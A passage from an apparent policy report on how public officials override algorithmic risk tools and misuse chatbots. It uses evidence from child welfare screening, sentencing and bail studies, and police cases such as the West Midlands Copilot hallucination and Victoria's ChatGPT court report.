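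Others see a loss of accountability. Without records of AI use, a legislature may be unable to tell how a chatbot influenced a text, even though a person signed it. Bárcena Juárez and Cardona-Gómez also expect informal limits to weaken as experienced staff leave and shortcuts become routine. This is plausible, but they surveyed people only once and did not examine logs or documents, so they could not observe such a decline. Older research on decision-support tools offers firmer support for the concern about accountability. Brayne and Christin concluded that predictive technologies had moved discretion to less visible parts of police and court organisations, where it is harder to hold anyone to account.

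Both readings can be true of the same practice, and much depends on whether the people who write the rules hear about it. Caseworkers who edited CANS scores had discovered that the payment formula penalised foster parents for a child's recovery. But state officials who looked only at the scores would have seen children with greater needs and no sign that the formula was the problem.

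## Decision records on how often officials depart from the tool

Agencies usually store both a tool's recommendation and the official's decision, so researchers can compare the two across thousands of real cases, including cases handled by officials who would never agree to an interview.

The records rarely show whether the tool was right or what the official's reasons were. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, had to use ethnography to trace pretrial officers' overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. Most of the studies below concern risk scores in American courts and child protection offices. Some of these scores are just points added up from a checklist, so the results are poor evidence about chatbots.

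### What an override rate can show

Suppose Marta's county buys a tool that recommends accepting or refusing each claim. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. Caseworkers override 30 recommendations, 10 that were wrong and 20 that were right. They correct a fifth of the tool's errors but add 20 of their own, so the county makes 60 wrong decisions instead of 50, and accuracy falls from 95 to 94 percent.

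| Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions in the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95 percent |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 94 percent |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 95 percent |
| 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 97 percent |

Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct. An override rate of 3 percent can therefore mean that oversight does harm, changes nothing or helps.

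The caseworkers who lowered accuracy to 94 percent were better than chance at spotting wrong recommendations. Of the 30 they changed, 10 were wrong, while a random 30 would have included only one or two. They still lowered accuracy because the tool was so rarely wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations had been wrong and the caseworkers had been equally good at telling right ones from wrong ones, they would have corrected 40 and spoiled about 17, raising accuracy from 80 to 82 percent. Some errors also do more harm than others. The county might prefer 94 percent accuracy if the 10 corrections kept families in their homes and the 20 new errors were small overpayments.

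A very low override rate is a little more informative, because it limits how many errors officials can have caught. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which affected the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in well under 1 percent of cases. If the software was wrong 5 percent of the time, they corrected fewer than a fifth of its errors, even if every change was right. But if it was almost never wrong, there was little to correct, and we can't tell from the rate which was true. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis.

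### Workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what officials do when a tool is wrong. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care or to be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of foster care is very high, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and workers can decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

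For a time, the tool received some wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a history, and showed workers the wrong scores. The county disclosed the fault and fixed it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Its data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, and it left out cases in which workers had no choice.

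Workers investigated 66 percent of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those the tool had marked by mistake. They were even better at finding risks that the tool had understated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators opened a case in more than half of the understated reports they followed up, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

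This is good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it doesn't show that they noticed the errors. They could open the same records that the tool had misread, so a worker who read a family's history might have investigated regardless of the score. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

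A score counts as "right" here if the tool would have given it with correct inputs, even if it rated a dangerous home as safe because nothing in the records suggested danger. The comparison therefore tests whether workers can make up for bad data, and is much weaker evidence of whether they can recognise a bad prediction.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, repeated the analysis with regressions, which allow for other differences between cases. They again found that workers mostly overrode wrong scores appropriately, but they also found slight automation bias where a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a report.

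### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Overrides in Allegheny also affected which families the county investigated. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers reduced the racial disparities the tool would have produced on its own. The county then sent them corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with those data. The figures below come from the corrected data, which cover January 2015 to mid-2018.

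| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5 percent | 42.7 percent | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 percent | 43.1 percent | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9 percent | 50.0 percent | 17.9 points |

The main finding held, but it compares workers with a fully automated system that the county never ran. Workers had a smaller gap between investigation rates for Black and white children than that system would have had, but the gap had hardly changed from their own earlier decisions. The simulated system would also have investigated 58 percent of all children, far more than the workers did, which makes a large gap in percentage points more likely. Its gap was larger in relative terms too. The tool alone would have investigated Black children about 36 percent more often than white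 children, while workers investigated them about 16 percent more often.

A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which was better. They also measured accuracy by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, and one of those outcomes, a child's removal from home, can result from the investigation itself. An agency that compares its staff's accuracy with its software's should probably expect an equally fragile result.

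### A trial in which children did better

A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty, because researchers can look at what happened to the children instead of asking who agreed with the score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025, revised February 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided each morning which reports to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children, chosen at random, the team could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. Using the score was voluntary, and teams recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

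Children whose teams had access to the score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. That decrease narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the decrease in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit meets it.

Yet teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. The share they investigated was about 30 percent, and it barely rose with the score, whether or not teams could see the score. An auditor who judged the tool by how closely staff followed it would have concluded that staff were ignoring it and the county had wasted its money.

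Grimon and Mills then asked whether teams should have followed the score more closely. Among top-scoring children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was far above average when teams lacked access to the tool but close to average when they had it. The teams' departures from the score therefore seem to have been mostly harmless, and a rule forcing them to investigate every top-scoring child would have gained little. Few children scored at the top of the scale, so this evidence is weaker than that for the overall fall in harm.

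The trial showed that access to the tool helped, but not how. The score summarised a family's history but did not account for the new allegation. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes since earlier reports in their notes. The score may have saved them some searching through old files, leaving them more attention for the new report. After the trial, the county made the tool available for all reports.

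Recordings from another Colorado county suggest that an observer might notice little of this. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, soon after it introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams could see the score for only some of them. The researchers found just two cases in which workers changed their decision because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, but discounted middling ones and those that differed from their own view, often because they thought the tool put too much weight on the past.

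This habit resembles selective adherence, and Eiermann and colleagues argue that it limits what such tools can achieve. But the trial suggests that a score can be useful even if hardly anyone changes a decision in direct response to it.

### Judges who had other aims

A judge may reject a tool's recommendation because the tool has a narrower purpose than the sentencing decision. Since July 2002, Virginia has used a points checklist to identify the quarter of eligible drug, larceny and fraud offenders who are least likely to reoffend. A ticked box on the judge's form marks them as recommended for an alternative to prison or jail, or for a shorter sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44 percent of cases.

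There is strong evidence that the recommendation still changed decisions near the cut-off score. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with defendants just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those who got the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges became harsher towards defendants without the recommendation, so the overall incarceration rate stayed the same, and reoffending did not fall.

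Age explains part of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more previous spells in prison or jail added only 9. Judges have traditionally treated young people as less to blame for their crimes, and continued to do so after the tool arrived. Defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, but the increase would have been about 15 percentage points if judges had followed the tool completely. The published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

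A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score has probably made an error if the sentence is meant only to prevent crime. But if the sentence should also reflect blame, she may have corrected for something the checklist was never designed to consider. Studying the records or improving the algorithm can't settle what the sentence is for.

Racial disparities increased in the courts where the tool had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

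An override rate also leaves out cases in which nobody used the tool. In Virginia, about 30 percent of the defendants who seemed eligible for a score had none. Some were probably not eligible, but court staff skipped the checklist for others, especially when the prosecutor had already agreed a fixed sentence with the defence.

### A recommendation without new information

In Kentucky, court officers interviewed people after their arrest, calculated a risk score and told a judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge then set bail within a few minutes. From June 2011, a new law changed the tool's recommendations so that everyone at low or moderate risk was recommended for release without a money payment. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the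 same.

Judges released people without requiring payment about 50 percent more often once the law recommended it, an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Better information can't explain the increase, since judges already knew the risk level. They apparently still demanded money in about half of the cases covered by the recommendation. To override it, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

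Black defendants gained less from the law than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less responsive to the recommendation. Megan Stevenson had found a similar pattern in 2018, in the first study of the reform. The statewide override rate alone would not have revealed this pattern. Albright's study shows that recommendations influence judges, but it did not test whether individual overrides were justified.

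### What useful overrides have in common

The best evidence of useful overrides comes from places where officials had information the tool lacked. Allegheny's workers could read the original records and had heard the caller's allegation, and the Colorado teams knew the contents of the new report. But in Virginia, judges' departures mostly reflected a different view of what young people deserve, and there is no sign that the judges predicted reoffending better than the checklist did.

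Caseworkers in St. Louis homelessness services made their decisions without a tool, so their records offer a comparison. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) used records from 2007 to 2014 to find simple rules that reproduced many of these decisions, and treated the rest as discretion. When caseworkers gave a household more intensive help than the rules predicted, that household stood to benefit more from the extra help than one chosen at random. The benefits were estimated with a statistical model, but they suggest that caseworkers had noticed something about the households that the rules missed.

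How much time officials have probably matters too, though none of these studies varied it. In the Colorado trial, the tool's benefits were concentrated in reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams spend longer on difficult reports, so either the time or the difficulty could explain this. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that Allegheny's workers had time to look at the underlying records. A Kentucky judge with a few minutes on the phone had much less chance to find a mistake.

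The effect of requiring a justification is harder to judge. After Allegheny introduced its tool, workers investigated 71 percent of the reports that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58 percent of similar reports before. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed, but workers might have investigated these reports anyway because they had the highest scores. Virginia's judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but they could ignore a recommendation for leniency and impose the usual sentence without explanation, and many did. Kentucky's judges had to give only a few words of explanation, yet their behaviour changed a great deal, which suggests that the effort of explaining was not the main reason they complied.

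Blame may have been more important. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove that a person she detained would have done nothing. Albright suggests that Kentucky's recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could say they had followed the legislature's advice. That fits the results, but judges may also have complied simply because the legislature had told them what it wanted.

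The result was also unexpected when Virginia introduced a separate checklist for sex offenders in 2001. The checklist could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, but people convicted of rape received sentences about 24 percent shorter after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac think judges felt safer being lenient when the checklist didn't flag someone as high risk, and several judges told them so. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

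If blame drives overrides, officials will mainly correct the errors that could get them into trouble. A hotline worker who misses a child in danger may end up in the newspapers, while one who sends an investigator to a safe family will rarely hear about it. In Allegheny, workers corrected scores that were too low much more consistently than scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. The fault may also have made low scores easier to correct, because it kept family histories out of the tool while workers could still read them.

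## Investigations of breaches in policing and child protection

An investigation gives more detail about a single case than the records of a decision-support tool, which cover thousands of decisions but contain little about each one. Investigators can demand emails and question everyone involved, so they can often establish which rule applied, what an official did with an AI tool and who knew about it. Some of the investigations below are still open, and the people under investigation may have done nothing wrong.

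### A football match that never took place

In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its fans in the stadium. Birmingham's safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others advise on event safety, had decided on 16 October to exclude the fans, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police.

The force seems to have had a policy on Microsoft Copilot. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, quotes the minutes of an ethics panel meeting on 17 September, at which an assistant chief constable said a policy on access and permitted uses had "already been written". Frontline officers would not get the tool because of its cost. The force was reserving it for office-based support staff and was still working out what training they needed. It is unclear what the policy allowed, or whether it was in effect on 5 September, when a member of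 staff ran the search that caused the problem.

Guildford (2026), the chief constable at the time, described that search in a letter to MPs. The force's intelligence manager had used Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and it returned a match against West Ham United that never took place. The manager emailed the false fixture to the silver commander, who ran the tactical planning and noted it in the plan. On 17 September, the day the ethics panel met, the manager repeated it at the first meeting of the senior "gold" group. It then went into a report dated 23 October for the safety advisory group.

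Somebody could have looked up the fixture at each of these steps. Everett's mayor trusted a development plan containing ChatGPT's text because many people had overseen it. In Birmingham several people handled one sentence, and perhaps each assumed that a colleague had checked it. The force's football officer also searched Google, but the error remained. As chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke (2026) found in his letter *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's own intelligence structure. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

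The dates suggest that the invented match did not lead to the fans' ban. The group made its decision a week before it received the report, and Cooke found that the police briefing on 16 October did not include the errors that first appeared in the report. However, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Copilot's answers therefore did reach the group before it decided.

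People also made mistakes without any known help from AI. The report put the number of Dutch police deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption", but the Dutch police told Cooke they had deployed 1,200. Cooke attributed the overstated case against the fans partly to confirmation bias. If that is right, a strict ban on Copilot would have prevented only some of the errors, because officers were also accepting weak claims from other sources that fitted their view.

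The invented match came to light because outsiders had strong reasons to read the report closely. The Sunday Times obtained a copy and reported in November that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. When MPs asked about the West Ham match on 1 December, Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. But another interviewee from the force told Cooke's inspectors that it was "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, four months after it took place, and he then corrected his evidence.

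The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since others in the force knew about the AI use by 6 January. It also wrote that later evidence "suggests" the use was unauthorised, which is weaker than a finding that the manager broke a rule. The manager may have lacked permission to use Copilot at all, or may have had access but used it for something the policy did not allow.

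Guildford retired in January after the home secretary said she had no confidence in him. The JC reported that the acting chief had suspended Copilot across the force. The suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026) reports that the force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work.

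The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, opened an inquiry. IOPC (2026) announced in January that the force had referred a senior officer and a staff member over its use of AI. In an August update, IOPC (2026) said it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations against Guildford and the officers mostly concern poor scrutiny and a lack of balance, for which they could face disciplinary action even if nobody had used Copilot. The IOPC had made no findings as of the August update.

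### Allegations against detectives in Derbyshire

Derbyshire Constabulary approved Copilot for its officers in May 2025, for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but barred them from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), relaying a BBC report, describes these conditions and the allegation that a senior detective broke them.

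During criminal investigations, the detective allegedly relied on AI to make policy decisions, to judge and handle risks, and to give reasons for what was decided. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive case details into it. An internal review of the detective's AI use led the force to refer the matter to the IOPC on 23 June 2026, and the IOPC began investigating in August. It is examining the period from May 2025, when the force approved the tool, to June 2026. The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, but there is no finding.

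If the allegations are true, an approved tool was used for forbidden purposes, and an outsider would have found it hard to tell some of the forbidden uses from permitted ones. A detective who writes down her reasons for not arresting a suspect and asks Copilot to tidy them up is using it to draft a report. If she asks Copilot to supply the reasons, she is using it in place of her own judgment, but the file may look the same. The condition on data also ruled out most of the drafting a detective might want help with, because almost every report on a live case contains operational or personal details. Copilot would therefore have been far more useful to an officer who relied on the approval and paid little attention to the condition.

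The second matter is a criminal investigation in Derbyshire. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported on 15 June that an officer was being investigated for perverting the course of justice, after allegedly using AI to create evidential material in several cases. By late August the force had suspended the detective, according to *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), a Police Professional article by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne. The detective had allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways intended to influence decisions on whether to charge suspects. Several rape convictions were under review, but the detective had not been charged. The force has not named the officer, and the senior detective in the IOPC case is also anonymous, so the two may be the same person.

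Inventing evidence would be forbidden even without an AI policy, and the criminal allegation would be just as serious if the detective had typed every word. But a chatbot could make this kind of misconduct quicker, and the text would read like ordinary casework. How the force first came to suspect the officer is not public.

The consequences reached other forces. In June, Alex Murray, head of the national PoliceAI centre, disclosed that several forces had been told not to use AI to write court statements and similar material because of doubts about its reliability, Police Professional reported. Murray knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. Thorne supports the pause and distinguishes checking a text against the original evidence from merely deciding that it looks reasonable. Thorne also warns against asking the chatbot how it reached its answer, since the explanation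 may be fabricated too.

### A court report in Victoria

The best-documented breach by a frontline official is a child protection worker's use of ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court in the Australian state of Victoria. Such reports help the court decide whether a child can safely stay at home. The state's information commissioner, who enforces its privacy law, published the findings of a completed investigation into the case in September 2024.

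The worker's employer, the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, had general rules on privacy and acceptable use of technology, but at the time it had no specific rules or training on generative AI. The worker said ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional, which fits Lipsky's account of officials coping with too many cases.

The commissioner concluded that the worker had entered personal and sensitive information about the case into ChatGPT, and so had disclosed it to a foreign company. The worker's report also wrongly cited a doll as a sign that the parents provided age-appropriate toys, when the child's father had allegedly used the doll for sexual purposes.

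A reviewer who compared that sentence with the file might have found every fact in it correct, because the child did have the doll. To catch the error, she would have needed to know what the doll meant for the child's safety. A rule requiring staff to "verify the facts" would not obviously have helped.

Parts of the report pointed to AI use because their wording did not match the worker's training or the department's usual language. The department informed the commissioner, reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit, and found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use. Network records showed that nearly 900 employees, about 13 percent of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Neither figure is a count of breaches, because odd phrasing is weak evidence of AI use and employees may have opened the website for reasons unrelated to work.

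The error did not change the outcome for the child. The department issued guidance on generative AI, but the commissioner thought guidance alone would not reduce the risk enough in child protection and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for two years from November 2024. The order made the rule much easier to enforce on office computers, but it could not stop workers from using the tools on their own phones. It also took the tools away from careful staff and did not reduce the number of court reports anyone had to write.

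### Facial recognition matches that nobody corroborated

American police who use facial recognition compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. Many departments' rules treat a match only as a lead and require officers to find other evidence before an arrest. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to show what officers had done. Fifteen of the departments had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting those people to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. One officer described an uncorroborated result in a report as a "100% match".

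Christopher Gatlin spent more than a year in jail after software matched him to a poor image of a man who had attacked a security guard near St. Louis. The guard, who had a brain injury and a hazy memory of the attack, picked Gatlin from a set of photographs, but police video shows a detective steering him towards that choice. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The victim's choice was weaker corroboration than it looked on paper. Facial recognition searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same face even if it belongs to the wrong man. A fingerprint, a phone record or a checked alibi would have tested the match independently. A department that wants real compliance has to define what counts as other evidence, because an officer who is already convinced will tend to accept whatever is quickest to get.

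Some of these breaches came to light because the person arrested could prove they were elsewhere or looked different from the attacker. The newspaper counted eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. It found the wider pattern by reading records, including those of cases where nobody had shown the suspect was innocent. These records are therefore better evidence of common practice than a list of scandals, although departments that keep detailed records may differ from those that don't.

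### Arizona officers who disclosed their use of AI

Two officers in Maricopa County, Arizona, faced difficulties in late 2026 after telling the court that they had used AI. Both were frontline officials using tools their employers had approved, and there is no evidence that either broke a rule.

The Arizona Department of Public Safety lets its troopers draft reports with software from the company Truleo. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), department policy requires a trooper to complete approved training, compare the draft with body-camera footage and other evidence, verify times, names, places and actions, and correct any errors. A supervisor must then review the report. These requirements are far more precise than most duties to check AI output.

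On 29 October a trooper arrested a man for allegedly driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour. The trooper's report described a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in field tests. It ended with a note that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and reflected the officer's own observations. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations. Fenzel therefore could not determine probable cause, the minimum of evidence needed to hold someone, and released the man. The release did not end the case, but the man missed his court date on 12 November.

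Prosecutors at the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies on 10 November about the use of AI in police narratives. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, presents the email as a warning, and The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes its contents. The prosecutors admitted that they did not know exactly what judges expected, and offered a model statement. In it, the officer declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, that every fact came from the officer's own investigation, and that AI did not help to determine probable cause.

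Two days later, police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance. The officer disclosed generating the report with Draft One, which writes a first draft from body-camera audio, and then reviewing and editing it. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge. The main reason seems to have been that the report mentioned no specific threats and no movement towards the alleged victim. He accepted the lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the officer had not explained how much AI contributed.

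Fenzel's question is reasonable because a court needs to know whether "six out of six" was the trooper's observation or a phrase the software supplied. But the model statement may not be a truthful answer. An officer whose software wrote the whole first draft from a recording has used AI for more than grammar and formatting, and could not truthfully sign that statement. If agencies add it to every report automatically, officers will comply only on paper, and some will sign a false statement in a criminal case.

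The driver's release also gives officers a reason to hide their use of AI. Had the trooper left out the last lines of the report, Fenzel would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Disclosure undid the trooper's arrest, at least for a while. An officer who writes with a free chatbot, in a field where many agencies have no rule on unapproved tools, would have even less reason to mention it. Two cases are too few to show whether officers will start to hide AI use.

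### How breaches come to light

None of these cases is known to have come to light through a supervisor's routine check of a document against its sources. In Birmingham, a newspaper, a foreign police force and a parliamentary committee examined the same report. In Victoria, someone noticed that the wording looked wrong. The facial recognition breaches emerged from court cases and a newspaper's search of records, and in Arizona the officers volunteered the information. The Derbyshire force learned of its senior detective's alleged AI use through an internal review, but what prompted the review is not public.

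Misuse of approved tools is probably easier to investigate. An employer that licenses Copilot can usually recover what staff typed into it, and may be able to reconstruct a year of use once it has a reason to look. It can't do that with a free chatbot on an officer's own phone. Recorded cases may therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves approved tools. Officials who read about these cases could also conclude that using a private phone is safer.

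Whether anyone discovers an invented claim also depends heavily on how much attention the document gets. The sentence about West Ham was easy to disprove, since anyone could look up the fixture, yet it went uncorrected inside the force for weeks. It was exposed only after the ban had become a national controversy. A similar invention in a routine report on a shoplifter would have had perhaps two readers, neither with any reason to doubt it. Most of Marta's letters have one reader outside the office, and one such reader, Mr Hale, does not know the regulations.

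### Whether officials are punished

Proceedings for misusing AI appear to be rare. Dorset Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request ref* (2026) reports that no officers or staff had faced disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI at work between January 2023 and the end of May 2026.

A nil return like this could have very different explanations. Dorset's staff may have followed the rules, or they may have broken them without the force noticing. A sergeant may have dealt with a breach in a quiet conversation, which would not count as disciplinary proceedings. The force may also have recorded a case under data protection without mentioning AI. Even if 100 people had misused AI and each had a 1 percent chance of facing proceedings, there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them did.

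An open investigation may not appear in such a count either. The IOPC stresses that a misconduct notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings, and almost a year after the Copilot search in Birmingham it was still deciding whether anyone had a case to answer. A force in the middle of a serious inquiry could therefore truthfully give the same answer as Dorset.

The few people whom investigators pursue can face severe penalties. If the IOPC's case against Guildford ended in a finding of gross misconduct, he would probably go on the list of people barred from police work. Perverting the course of justice can lead to prison. But deterrence also depends on the chance of detection, and an officer who has never heard of anyone in her force getting caught may treat that chance as zero, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference to her.

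Organisations have often responded by restricting everyone. West Midlands Police suspended Copilot for the whole force, and the Victorian department had to block chatbots for all its staff. This is quick and stops the most visible risk, but it restricts officers who checked every sentence as much as those who checked none. It also removes the approved tool that gave staff a reason not to use AI on their phones.

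### Why careful users stay out of sight

Cases that begin with an error give a distorted picture of who breaks AI rules, because careless users are more likely to be caught. Suppose 1,000 officials each write one document with a forbidden chatbot, and 900 check the text carefully while 100 barely read it. If a serious error remains in 1 percent of the careful users' documents and 20 percent of the others, the careful users produce 9 flawed documents and the careless ones 20. The remaining 971 documents contain no serious error that could expose the rule-breaking. If every error has the same chance of being noticed, about two-thirds of the people caught will be careless, although nine in ten users are careful.

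The Birmingham and Victoria cases therefore do not show that officials who use chatbots without approval usually trust them blindly. They also do not show whether such officials make more errors than colleagues who write everything themselves, because nobody searched the colleagues' work in the same way.

Officials who hide their use of AI can expose clients' details even when they use it carefully. The most skilful misconduct is the hardest to detect. If a detective had a chatbot slant a case summary towards a charge and then removed every false statement, the summary would pass a fact-check, and the defence would have no odd sentence to question.

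Investigators can reduce this bias by starting from all users or all files, whether or not anything went wrong. The Washington Post came closer to this when it read arrest records from 23 departments. The Victorian department did too when it counted visits to ChatGPT and found that nearly 900 people had visited the site, while the original complaint had concerned one person. But the department still had to guess what those people had used ChatGPT for, and it could not count anyone who had used a phone.

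## Which rule designs officials can follow in practice

Organisations that discover a breach often ban the tool for everyone. Whether a ban or any other rule works depends partly on whether officials can follow it in their everyday work. Research on workplace rules from before ChatGPT is of some help in judging this.

Leisha DeHart-Davis, an American scholar of public administration, calls an effective rule "green tape", in contrast to red tape. In her theory, a rule works if its design suits its purpose and the people who follow, explain or enforce it are willing to cooperate. She expects this to be more likely when a rule has five features: it is written down, its requirements help achieve its purpose, it imposes as much control as that purpose needs and no more, managers apply it consistently, and the people it affects understand what it is for.

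*Green Tape and Public Employee Rule Abidance* (DeHart-Davis, 2009) tested green tape theory with a postal survey of employees in four cities in the American Midwest. Four of the theory's five features of effective rules were associated with more rule-following. This is only a correlation, and people who like to follow rules may also rate the rules more favorably.

Experiments have since addressed this problem for two of the marks. In *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues, 2018), 74 public administration students imagined that they were supervisors and decided whether to follow a rule requiring them to suspend an employee for a week for unexcused absences. Their choice depended strongly on whether the rule was written. Together with a second experiment on public managers and a survey of two local governments, the results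 suggest that people follow rules more when the rules are written and when managers apply them consistently. *Written Versus Unwritten Rules* (DeHart-Davis, Chen and Little, 2013) found that written rules tend to have more logical designs than unwritten ones.

None of this research concerned AI, and a supervisor who suspends someone else is in a different position from a caseworker who has to give up a tool that saves her time. Consistency may not prevent well-meant breaches either, since Fleming found that it made child welfare workers more willing to break rules to help others. The five marks are still useful for finding weaknesses in a rule before officials do.

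### A ban, a label and a review

An agency can write a ban on chatbots in one sentence, and its purpose is usually clear. But a ban meant to keep clients' details away from technology companies works only if staff obey it, and an official who switches to her own phone may expose the same details where the agency can't see it. A complete ban also forbids uses that put no client at risk, such as asking for help with a spreadsheet formula. Staff will also notice that managers apply the ban inconsistently if their director uses ChatGPT to write speeches.

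Rules that require officials to label AI text often leave the label's purpose unclear. A label could help the agency trace an error later, or it could help the reader judge how far to trust a letter. To trace an error, the agency needs the tool's name and the date in its own files, while the reader mainly needs to know whether a person checked the text. Washington State's format includes the exact prompt, which is too much for a simple grammar correction. That may be one reason reporters found no labels in the records of Everett and Bellingham.

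A rule that tells officials to "review the output" of an AI tool leaves each of them to decide what a review is, and rereading a draft is a poor way to catch an invented deadline. Marta's county could instead tell her to check the deadline, the cited rule and the reason for refusal against their sources. That instruction is longer, but it may be less work to follow because she can skim the rest of the letter.

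In *Green Tape in Organizations* (UNC School of Government, 2015), DeHart-Davis also recommends giving the people who must follow a rule a say in its design. Everett did some of this in July 2025, when it asked its employees' unions to comment on its draft AI policy. Caseworkers could have told Marta's county that approving an assistant only for "internal correspondence" excluded most of what they write.

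### Banning by default

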